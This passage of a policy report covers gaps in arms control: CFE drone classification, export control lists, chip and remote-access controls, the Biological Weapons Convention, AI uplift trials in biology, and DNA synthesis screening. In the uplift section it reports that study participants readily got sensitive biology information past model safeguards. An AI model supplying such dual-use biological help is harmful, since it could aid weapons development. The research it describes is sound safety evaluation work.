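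Other drones fall outside the treaty's limits. A small helicopter drone that drops unguided grenades does not count as an attack helicopter, which must have guided weapons and an aiming system for them. A ground robot with a machine gun fits none of the specific descriptions of tanks and armoured vehicles, which require a heavy gun or the ability to carry infantry. Drones that crash into their targets are harder to classify because the treaty's definitions do not make clear whether they are aircraft that use weapons or are themselves weapons, like cruise missiles.

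Counting small drones in a category meant for jets would make the limit absurd, but leaving them out of every category would mean they faced no limit. *Wege des völkerrechtlichen Umgangs mit Kampfdrohnen*, an article by Mützenich and Bieger on combat drones in international law, sets out steps for bringing such drones into the CFE Treaty. The obvious solution would be new categories with much higher ceilings, but adding them would require negotiating an amendment.

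The negotiators chose which weapons to limit with the aim of preventing a surprise attack, but only the limits were binding. A country could therefore regain the ability to launch such an attack with drones, long-range missiles and better sensors while staying within all five ceilings. A rule that limited the ability itself would cover these too, but inspectors would then have to judge what an army could do instead of counting its weapons.

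### Ships, the Urals and two alliances

The treaty applied on land and left out ships and the aircraft based on them. A separate political declaration dealt with naval aircraft based on land. After signing, the Soviet Union argued that equipment belonging to its marines and coastal defence units was exempt. In June 1991 it accepted binding obligations on that equipment, and the other signatories then moved ahead with ratification.

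The eastern boundary gave the Soviet Union another way to avoid the limits. Before the signing it moved thousands of weapons behind the Urals, where the limits did not apply. This displacement was simpler than under the naval treaties, since only the weapons' location changed. Moscow later promised to destroy many of them, but in the autumn of 1995 Russia admitted that it had dealt with only 2,500 of 8,000 tanks and armoured vehicles there, according to IFSH, a German peace research institute. The drafters had foreseen part of this problem and allowed a party to leave the treaty if another built up tanks, artillery or the other listed weapons outside the limits on a threatening scale. The clause did not mention any other kind of weapon.

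The treaty's two-alliance structure became outdated before its other parts. The Warsaw Pact's military alliance ended in March 1991, before the treaty took effect. The treaty survived because it bound individual states, which it sorted into two groups according to the alliance treaties they had signed. The groups did not change when the alliances did, so when Poland joined NATO in 1999, its tanks still counted towards the eastern ceiling.

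In November 1999 the parties signed an adapted treaty that replaced the group ceilings with limits for each country and each territory. Only Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine ratified it. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew troops from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised at the summit where the treaty was signed. Linkage held up an agreement whose terms both sides had already accepted, as it had with the Soviet package at Reykjavik.

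### Suspension and withdrawal

In July 2007 President Putin announced that Russia would suspend the treaty, and it did so on 12 December. Russia's demands concerned NATO's refusal to ratify the adapted treaty, deployments in new member states, limits on Russia's own flanks, and the four NATO members, including the Baltic states, that had never joined the treaty. None involved a weapon the treaty had failed to cover. The UK government's *Vehicle & Aircraft Holdings* (2017) reports that Russian data stopped with the suspension, which ended the treaty's main benefit for Russia's neighbours. In 2015 Russia also stopped attending the Joint Consultative Group.

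Russia formally withdrew on 7 November 2023, in the second year of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. NATO's members announced the same day that they would suspend their own obligations. Sullivan (2023), in *Statement by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States' Suspension*, said that Russia's withdrawal and the war had fundamentally changed the circumstances on which the parties had based their consent. He said the American suspension, which took effect on 7 December, would remove restrictions on planning, deployments and exercises. Because the allies suspended their obligations rather than withdrawing, they can resume them later. Nearly all the other parties have since suspended theirs too.

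*The CFE Treaty Is Dead* (Simonet, 2025) asks whether the treaty could still inspire a ceasefire in Ukraine. Its zones with low limits and its requirement of notice before equipment leaves storage would suit a ceasefire line. But its ceilings would need a new basis because they balanced two alliances and placed Russia and Ukraine in the same group. In 1995 Russia had nearly twice as much of the limited equipment as Ukraine, and nothing in the treaty was meant to equalize them.

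## Export control lists, and controls on shared inputs such as chips

The parties to the CFE Treaty could update its list of weapons only if nobody objected. Four groups of exporting countries follow the same rule for their own, much longer lists. These groups do not limit their members' own forces. Their members agree on which goods to sell with care, to make certain weapons harder for other countries to obtain.

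### How the supplier groups work

| Group | Formed | What its list covers | Russia a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear equipment, materials and technology | Yes |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Items useful for making chemical and biological weapons | No |
| Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) | 1987 | Missiles and drones able to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and items for making them | Yes |
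| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and related dual-use goods | Yes |

SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes all four export control regimes as informal groups that act by consensus. Each entry on their lists describes an item, usually with a technical threshold such as the power of a laser or the length of the DNA chain that a machine can build. Member governments require exporters to get a licence for anything that fits the description, and each government decides for itself whether to grant one. Exporters usually need no licence for items below the threshold, although governments can also restrict sales to particular buyers or for particular uses. Many non-members copy the lists, and the European Union writes them into its law.

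The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced COCOM, a Cold War committee through which Western states kept technology from the Soviet bloc. According to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the American non-profit NTI, COCOM's 17 members began work on a successor in 1993, when governments wanted to open trade in advanced technology to Russia. Russia joined the new group and, because decisions required consensus, could block any change.

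### Can lists keep up?

Nelson (2022) argues in *How Emerging Technology Is Breaking Arms Control* that new products now appear faster than diplomats and engineers can add them to export control lists. Weapon designs and the software that runs weapons are also increasingly digital, so people can email abroad what they once had to ship. Together these trends spread the means of making weapons to states that may never build them but could do so quickly.

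Some of her examples concern delay, such as a new kind of 3D printer that faces no controls until somebody lists it. Others concern goods that lists handle badly however quickly they are updated, such as the design files from which people can print handguns, grenades or parts for nuclear centrifuges. New technologies also fall into gaps between the lists, since each group deals with its own field.

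In 2013, Wassenaar members agreed to control software for breaking into computer networks, to keep it from governments that spy on their citizens. The proposed controls were so broad that they also covered tools for defending networks, and companies feared they would disrupt the bug bounties paid to researchers, often abroad, who find flaws in company systems. After strong protests, the United States reopened the question, and the members eventually agreed on workable controls.

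Export control lists have long been slow to change, however. Nelson recounts that supplier countries set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's first nuclear test in 1974, and modernised its list only in the early 1990s, after Iran had used uncontrolled technology in its nuclear programme. Email did not cause that delay of more than fifteen years. Her argument about digital transfers is stronger, because customs officers can inspect physical goods, but rules about files depend mostly on the sender's honesty.

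Nelson would keep the lists, but she wants governments to update them faster, involve industry more, warn one another across the four groups, and start from threats instead of technologies. The CFE negotiators did something like the last of these when they started from surprise attack and worked back to five kinds of equipment. But an exporter has to know whether a particular machine needs a licence, so someone must still turn the threat into a description with numbers in it.

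### The missile regime and drones

The MTCR's strictest rule applies to Category I, which includes missiles and uncrewed aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* explains that members are to treat requests to export these with a "strong presumption of denial". They have more freedom over Category II, which covers less capable systems and many components. The founders' aim in 1987 was to keep other countries from acquiring the means to deliver nuclear weapons, and members extended it to chemical and biological weapons in 1992. The guidelines do not cover crewed aircraft.

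This rule works poorly for drones. The American Reaper flies slowly, fires small missiles and returns to base, but the guidelines put it in the same category as a large cruise missile because it exceeds both thresholds. The F-16 fighter carries a much heavier load but is exempt because it has a pilot on board.

From 2017 the United States sent the other members a series of proposals to relax the rule for some drones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). Supporters said that foreign manufacturers were taking customers from American ones. Opponents wanted to keep standards that many experts regard as effective. Washington then changed its own reading of the rule:

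- In 2020 it said it would treat a "carefully selected subset" of Category I drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres per hour as Category II.
- In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration told officials to be more flexible case by case, not only about drones but also about some Category I missiles and space rockets for partners with strong export controls, as CSIS, a Washington think tank, reported.
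- On 15 September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review requests for drones in much the same way as requests for crewed fighters.

Reuters (2025) expected the last change to open sales to the United Arab Emirates and to countries in Eastern Europe. An American official told Reuters that the United States would become "the premier drone provider instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* repeats the remark. China is not a member of the MTCR, although according to NTI it has agreed to apply the guidelines. If the official was right about the market, the rule had partly moved buyers to other suppliers without keeping drones from them.

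The 800-kilometre-per-hour test was a sensible fix in itself, since speed distinguishes a slow patrol drone from most cruise missiles better than payload does. The way the United States adopted it matters more for the other members, because if one government can reclassify a weapon by reinterpreting the guidelines, Russia can too. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* calls for more radical reform than the official changes, on the grounds that selling better American missiles and drones to chosen partners now helps security.

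Nelson's explanation is incomplete. The threshold did go out of date, but the members knew that and had American proposals before them for years. They disagreed about whether more countries should have armed drones.

### Ten small drones

The opposite weakness affects less capable systems. Suppose a country buys ten drones that can each fly 250 kilometres with a 50-kilogram warhead. Each drone is below both Category I thresholds, but together they can carry 500 kilograms, which is the payload threshold.

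Nobody can divide a nuclear warhead among ten drones, so the threshold still works for that purpose. Ordinary explosive does more damage when divided. The area that a blast damages grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the weight of explosive:

area ∝ W^(2/3)

Ten 50-kilogram charges therefore damage about 10 × (50/500)^(2/3) ≈ 2.2 times the area that one 500-kilogram charge does. They can also hit ten separate targets, and a defender needs at least ten interceptors to stop them all.

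The drones still need to find their targets, and for that a buyer might use commercial satellite pictures, a civilian navigation receiver and image-recognition software running on an ordinary processor. Each has many peaceful uses, and a licensing officer who looked at any of them alone would have little reason to object. Together they make a cheap version of the combination of sensors, AI and accurate missiles that Trinkunas and Lin worried about. Officials who specialise in missiles would look at the drone, while the processor and the sensor would come under the Wassenaar list, leaving the kind of gap between groups that Nelson describes.

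Lowering the payload threshold to 50 kilograms would cover these drones, along with many that farmers, surveyors and delivery firms use. Governments could instead set a threshold on the total that one buyer acquires. American officials have recently done something similar with computing power.

### Russia's veto, and lists outside the groups

Nelson published her article two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Since then, Russia has used its seat in three of the groups to veto new entries. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* found that in 2025 the groups could still make incremental updates and continue technical discussions, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reported updated lists that December. But Wassenaar members have failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022.

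Other members have gone ahead without Russia. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Finland and Sweden each adopted national controls on some emerging technologies, with differences in wording and coverage, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. In November 2025 the EU put items that Russia had blocked, among them quantum computers and equipment for making chips, into a common "500 series". It extended the series on 20 November 2026. The National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) describes the changes, of which four show the pattern:

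| Item | Old threshold for control | New threshold | Who agreed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain single-mode industrial lasers | 1 kW | 2 kW | International groups |
| Rechargeable battery cells | 350 Wh/kg | 500 Wh/kg | International groups |
| Machines that build DNA and RNA | Chains over 1,500 bases | Chains over 500 bases | Australia Group |
| Data-centre chips, in units of processing performance | 6,000 | 1,600, if dense enough | EU members only |

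The groups could agree to loosen controls on lasers and batteries. The tighter rule on DNA machines, which works alongside separate screening of DNA orders, came from the one group Russia does not belong to.

This weakens Nelson's point about speed. Wassenaar's specialists had already discussed quantum computers, chips and 3D printing in enough detail for governments to write the results into their own laws. The EU's member states formally committed to the blocked controls in May 2025 and had them in force by November. In these fields the experts had largely kept pace with the technology, and the consensus rule delayed the entries.

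Some officials have considered a "Wassenaar minus one" that would exclude Russia, according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024). SIPRI notes that proposals for alternative groups have made little headway, and that in March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings.

Discussion of combined effects also continues. At its June 2026 meeting, the Australia Group (2026) updated its lists and discussed the convergence of chemistry and biology, as well as the benefits and risks of AI.

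### Restricting an input that many weapons need

Lists of finished goods depend on somebody recognising each dangerous item. A government can also restrict an input that many weapons share, however weapon makers might use it. The main example is the advanced chips that companies use to train and run AI models.

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. According to the official reasons quoted in Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022), the controls were meant to make it harder for China to build advanced military systems, including weapons of mass destruction; improve autonomous weapons; make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate; and abuse human rights.

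Controls on chips can address several interacting technologies at once, because the same chips can help a state search satellite images for mobile launchers, plan a strike and design a weapon. In the invented example of 1,000 warheads, better software could lower the share that survives a first strike. A control on chips can limit that software before anyone has written it. Officials can also count chips, and one company, Nvidia, makes most of the advanced ones in question.

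The controls still use thresholds, usually for total processing performance, a measure of a chip's peak computing power. The EU covers chips that score at least 6,000. Since November it has also covered data-centre chips that score at least 1,600 if their performance density, which is the score divided by the area of advanced silicon in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. For example, a hypothetical data-centre chip that scores 4,000 would need a licence if it had 600 square millimetres of advanced silicon, because its density would be 6.7. With 800 square millimetres its density would be 5.0, and this entry would not cover it. The density test stops buyers from replacing one controlled chip with several smaller ones built just as densely.

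A threshold of this kind is a poor guide to military value. A drone that recognises vehicles may need only a processor well below any of these limits. A trained AI model consists of numbers called weights, which anyone who has them can copy and send. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included a control on model weights, but the government never enforced the rule and has now abolished the control, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Nelson's point about email therefore applies to model weights, the most valuable product of the chips.

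### Renting chips instead of buying them

The 2022 controls covered shipments, so a Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent time on the same chip in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, had advised that a provider of computing power needs no licence for the service because it ships nothing to its customer. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

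A rule in force since 19 November 2026, described in the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), covers this gap. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give companies headquartered in China, or in other countries on an American restricted list, access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The rule also applies to companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries. Computing power in separate data centres counts towards the threshold if the centres share workloads.

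Twelve million units equal about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 330 of its newer ones, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.) This limit applies to the combined total, and the missile regime has no such limit for small drones.

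The rule still applies after a chip is sold. If a data centre later starts renting to a restricted customer above the limit, it needs permission at that point, and centres already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. Suppliers must keep records of how the centre checks its customers, and a centre's refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. The rule also applies when a data centre trains models for a restricted company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences, with an exception for American companies.

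A determined customer could still rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centres. That would be awkward for training one large model, which needs the chips to work together, but much less so for running many copies of a finished one. Enforcement depends on what the data centre's operator knows about its customers' owners and what it chooses to tell the supplier. The rule's legal basis is also open to challenge. WilmerHale notes that BIS had pressed Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. The House passed a bill in January 2026, but the rule came before any such law was enacted.

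### What the chip controls cost, and whether they slow China

Most users of these chips have no military purpose, so controls on them reach far into civilian business. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, put the biggest American technology companies' spending on computing clusters this year at some $670 billion, about 2% of US output. The new rule exempts systems that recommend products and videos to consumers, because they too can run on large numbers of advanced chips. Chip designers in Israel and other countries outside a favoured group face immediate disruption unless they already have approval, according to Holland & Knight. Data centres in five more countries must wait for licences that their competitors elsewhere do not need.

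The evidence on China's supply of computing power is fairly strong. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese AI chipmaker, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if China cannot get foreign memory chips. Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot paused new subscriptions when it neared the limit of its server capacity.

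Many chips still reach China despite export controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Business Standard cites a former OpenAI researcher who found that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China.

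The controls' effect on Chinese AI models is harder to judge. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, narrowed the gap between models that anyone can download and the best American ones. That may mean the controls failed, though if its developers used barred American chips, it is better evidence of leakage than of China's ability to do without them. In testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, the analyst Kyle Chan said that Chinese companies and policymakers were concentrating on efficient models and on getting industry to use them, partly because of limited computing power. He also cited a shortage of capital and government priorities, and nobody can observe what the same companies would have built with unlimited chips. The controls have probably made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China and slowed its developers somewhat, without keeping them far from the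 frontier.

All of this evidence concerns commercial AI. It does not show that the 2022 controls achieved their first purpose, which was to make Chinese weapons worse or delay them.

### Restrictions that one side imposes

The United States uses chip controls to restrict China while accepting no limit on its own computing power, so the controls are not arms control in the sense of agreed restraint between states. China has made no promises under them, and American officials have no right to inspect Chinese data centres. The supplier groups are a little closer to arms control because their members agree on rules with one another, but those rules mainly restrict countries outside the groups.

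A single government can also loosen such controls at will. In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. Under a rule that followed in January, officials consider applications case by case (BIS, *News and Updates*), and sales to China may be up to half the volume that American customers receive of the same product (Federal Register, 2026). SIPRI says that the Trump administration has used export controls as leverage in trade talks, and that their original aims included keeping America's technological lead as well as limiting China's armed forces. A future agreement between the two countries could not simply copy these rules, because Beijing rejects the purposes that make them useful to Washington.

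Export controls give the target country a strong reason to look for ways around them. Nelson quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis's warning that banning an activity "may make it more attractive", and Chan describes China's drive to build nearly all of the chip supply chain at home. Since 2023 China has also responded with its own controls on critical minerals and the technology for processing them, which SIPRI says have disrupted civilian and military supply chains worldwide. After the November rule, China's foreign ministry accused Washington of breaking understandings between the two countries and promised "necessary measures".

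## Biological weapons and the combination of biology, AI and automation

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans biological weapons by their purpose, whereas export controls rely on lists of goods. No invention can therefore fall outside the BWC by definition. The treaty is still weak in practice because its 189 parties have no agreed way to find out who is breaking it, which suggests that outdated definitions are not the main fault of existing arms control.

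### A ban defined by purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing, acquiring, transferring or stockpiling germs or toxins (poisons from living things) "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" (quoted in Brockmann, Bauer and Boulanin, *Bio Plus X*, SIPRI, 2019). It also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had banned only the use of biological weapons in war.

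The Biological Weapons Convention uses a general-purpose criterion, which bans anything intended for a forbidden purpose without listing the technologies it covers. A company may grow a dangerous bacterium to make a vaccine, but a state that grows the same bacterium to fill bombs breaks the treaty. The rule applies equally to a germ found in soil in 1950 and one that a computer designed last month. The convention therefore covers new kinds of biological weapon without further negotiation, which Agreed Statement D to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required for future missile defences.

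However, outsiders cannot easily tell the purpose of biological research, because vaccine and weapons research use much the same equipment and skills and the BWC has no inspectors. The treaty is also vaguer about research than about developing weapons. Brockmann and colleagues think this leaves it poorly equipped to keep up with fast-moving science.

The largest known violation of the BWC did not depend on new technology. *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (Cross and Carus, 2025) reports that the Soviet Union ran a weapons programme for more than six decades, employing tens of thousands of people, and that American intelligence grossly underestimated it. The Soviet Union was a party to the BWC, but the convention's broad wording did not stop a government willing to lie about its purposes. The paper also finds that the number of state programmes peaked at ten in the late 1970s,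 just after the convention took effect.

In place of inspections, the parties may submit annual reports on their laboratories, vaccine plants and relevant laws. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, found that 60 of the 189 parties had reported every year since 2020, and that 35 had never reported since the system began in 1987. They attribute the gaps less to political resistance than to a lack of staff and continuity in government offices. The BWC's support unit had three people in 2019, and unpaid contributions forced the parties to shorten their meeting in 2018.

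The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also uses a general-purpose criterion, but has more means of implementing it than the BWC. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in a type and quantity suited to that purpose. Its three lists of chemicals determine what states must declare and which sites inspectors routinely visit. The treaty's own organisation, the OPCW, carries out the inspections and, unlike the BWC, has a scientific advisory board of 25 experts.

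The lists guide inspectors, but the ban also covers chemicals that are not on them. The nerve agent used to poison a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in 2018 was not listed, but using it as a weapon was already illegal. The parties added it and related chemicals in 2019. Monitoring weakens when these lists are out of date, but an out-of-date export control list may leave a product with no control at all.

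Copying the whole design into biology would be difficult. An army needs tonnes of a chemical agent, but living agents multiply, so a small sample reveals little about a state's plans. Cross and Carus note that large biological programmes have tended to keep factories ready rather than hold stockpiles. They expect any verification to be highly intrusive and expensive, and think it might still miss violations. A scientific board would be much easier to copy. Brockmann and colleagues report that the parties broadly supported a better review of new science but could not agree on how to arrange it.

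### How 3D printing, AI and robots affect the risk

*Bio Plus X* examines three technologies that are converging with biology. The table summarises its findings as of 2019:

| Technology | Possible help to a weapons programme | What limited that help | Existing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D printing | Laboratory equipment and drone parts made out of reach of export controls | Skilled work before, during and after printing | Under discussion in all the export control groups, with no specific control on printers of living tissue |
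| AI | Analysis of genetic data that might point to more harmful agents | Shortage of data, expertise and laboratory testing | Mostly voluntary principles drawn up by companies |
| Robotics | Faster testing in automated laboratories, and drones as a means of delivery | Difficulty of preparing an agent that survives storage and release | Large drones on the missile regime's list, small ones covered only if the exporter knows of a weapons purpose |

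The technologies share several risks. They automate manual work and may allow attacks on more specific targets. They also turn biological knowledge into data that hackers can steal or alter. Private companies develop most of them for civilian customers, so governments have less influence over their direction than they once had over military technology.

Some of the examples combine two or three technologies. A "cloud laboratory", for instance, is a robotic laboratory whose customers send in samples and order experiments online. Customers need fewer facilities and trained staff of their own, and AI can analyse the large amounts of data the laboratory produces. The companies that run these laboratories ask customers for an affiliation with a firm or university, so customers cannot be fully anonymous.

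Such combinations matter because a weapons project consists of several steps, all of which must succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 50% chance of succeeding at each of four steps. Its chance of completing the project is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. If either AI or robots made one step certain, the chance would double to 12.5%. If AI and robots each made a different step certain, it would rise to 25%, whereas adding the two separate gains to the original chance would give only about 19%. AI and robotics therefore interact in the strict sense that each makes the other more useful.

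Safeguards can lower the odds in the same way. If one reduced the group's chance at one of the two remaining steps from 50% to 5%, the overall chance would fall to 2.5%, lower than before the group had AI and robots. Real steps are not independent and nobody knows the true odds, but one strong barrier can offset progress elsewhere. In 2019, Brockmann and colleagues thought such barriers still held, because automation simplified only some of the steps and much of the rest depended on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot get from written instructions. They rated the risk from combining biology with 3D printing as moderate and warned against exaggerating the effect of all three technologies.

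### Why the existing bodies miss the connections

The study's main criticism is that treaty bodies interact much less than the technologies they govern. One reason is that their memberships differ. In 2019 the BWC had 183 parties, the Australia Group 43 participants and the missile regime 35. The export control groups had resisted discussing their overlapping lists together because different states belonged to each. Another reason is that officials who work on one treaty may have no authority to raise the subject of another. National ministries divide the work in similar ways.

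Controlling technologies separately can leave unintended gaps. A laser inside a 3D printer may need an export licence because it is used in conventional weapons, but the officials who set the threshold may never have considered what the printer could do for a biological programme. Reviews of the Biological Weapons Convention had considered drones and cloud laboratories without producing any concrete guidance, and no party had submitted a formal paper on 3D printing. The same few governments wrote most of the papers the reviews received.

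National authorities also disagree about how far export controls apply to research. In 2012 Dutch officials required a scientist to obtain an export licence before publishing research on how a bird flu virus could spread between mammals. American researchers published similar work without one, after a scientific advisory board became involved. The Australia Group's list exempts "basic scientific research", but governments have found it hard to say what counts as basic.

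Brockmann and colleagues recommend a scientific board for the BWC, more contact between the existing bodies, and national working groups of officials from ministries such as health, science and foreign affairs. They also recommend codes of conduct and compulsory courses on research ethics and biosafety for science students. They do not propose one treaty for all these technologies, and a new joint prohibition would add little because the BWC already bans biological weapons whichever combination of technologies produced them. The proposals are modest but fit the problem, since governments mainly need to notice new combinations in time and recognise a forbidden purpose.

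### Whether AI helps people without training

*Bio Plus X* appeared before the public could use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Researchers have since tested whether LLMs give beginners abilities that used to require training, an effect they call uplift.

The largest laboratory test is a randomised trial that ran from June to August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Seventy-seven could use the leading AI models of the time, without the filters that block dangerous answers, and 76 had only the internet. All worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their tasks stood in for the main steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence, but the virus they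 tried to produce was harmless. The assessors did not know which group had submitted each sample.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, though chance could explain the difference. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than twice as likely.

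Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The result therefore does not show that AI was useless, but it does suggest that practical skill was an obstacle. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. The AI group's confidence in the models also fell as the weeks passed.

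AI helped far more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The models alone often did better than the people using them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

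The two studies measured different things, so their ratios are not directly comparable. But together they suggest that in 2025 AI helped beginners much more with understanding and planning than with laboratory work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they ask better questions and can spot wrong answers. If so, trials with beginners may understate how much AI would help a small group of biology graduates.

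Earlier studies were smaller and found less. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares them ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Two studies from 2024 found no significant uplift. A 2025 laboratory test with eight participants found no evidence of uplift, and the results of another with ten tended to favour the AI group, but that test was too small to be conclusive. A later trial reported a 2.5-fold improvement with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

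Automation may weaken the laboratory barrier by removing some of the handwork. *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes tests combining biology and software, on which leading AI agents matched or exceeded human experts. In a separate demonstration, a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which successfully joined pieces of DNA. SIPRI was worried about this combination of biology, AI and automation in 2019. Hong and colleagues caution that their result may not apply to AI connected to tools that automate laboratory work, and that it does not estimate the worst case.

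All this evidence also becomes outdated quickly, since the trials used models from 2025 and current ones are much stronger. The developers' comparisons have changed too. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which beginners wrote plans with either the company's new model or Moonshot's downloadable Kimi K3, to measure how much the new model would add to what people could already get. The differences were not statistically significant, nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and the company's laboratory trials of more capable models are at an early stage.

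### Screening orders for DNA

A genetic sequence is a text file, so Nelson's point about emailed designs applies to it. But the file has no biological effect until somebody makes the molecule it describes. Researchers usually order synthetic DNA from specialist companies, though some laboratories now have benchtop machines that make it on site. Screening orders adds a safeguard at the point where a digital design becomes physical material. It works whether the customer got the design from a textbook, a colleague or an AI model. Synthetic DNA is therefore a shared input, like the advanced chips that the United States restricts.

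Jason Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, explains that screening has two parts. The company first compares the ordered sequence with databases of known germs and toxins. If it finds a match of concern, it then looks into the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. The first check works like an export control list. The second focuses on purpose, as the BWC does, and resembles the chemical treaty's use of lists to decide where to look.

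Companies began screening gene synthesis orders voluntarily. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace the practice to 2002, when the chemical synthesis of poliovirus showed that the technology could be misused. The main industry group formed in 2009, and by 2019 its members accounted for about 80% of commercial gene synthesis. Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, argues that screening remains "largely an honor system", in which a company that skips the checks saves money and may win the order.

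The United States has made screening partly compulsory by attaching it to research funding. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the government's health preparedness agency, records that the first such conditions came out in April 2024, and that a presidential order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace them. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months after its deadline, and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main requirements:

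- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with software that the government's standards institute, NIST, has verified. They must also check who their customers are, tell the authorities about suspicious orders and store their records for eight years or more.
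- A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under set conditions.
- Violators can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy does not bind private companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals, and a later administration could change it. Bipartisan bills in both chambers of Congress would go further. One of them, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would require screening by every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. If Congress does not pass the bills by early January 2027, their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. California is considering a similar law.

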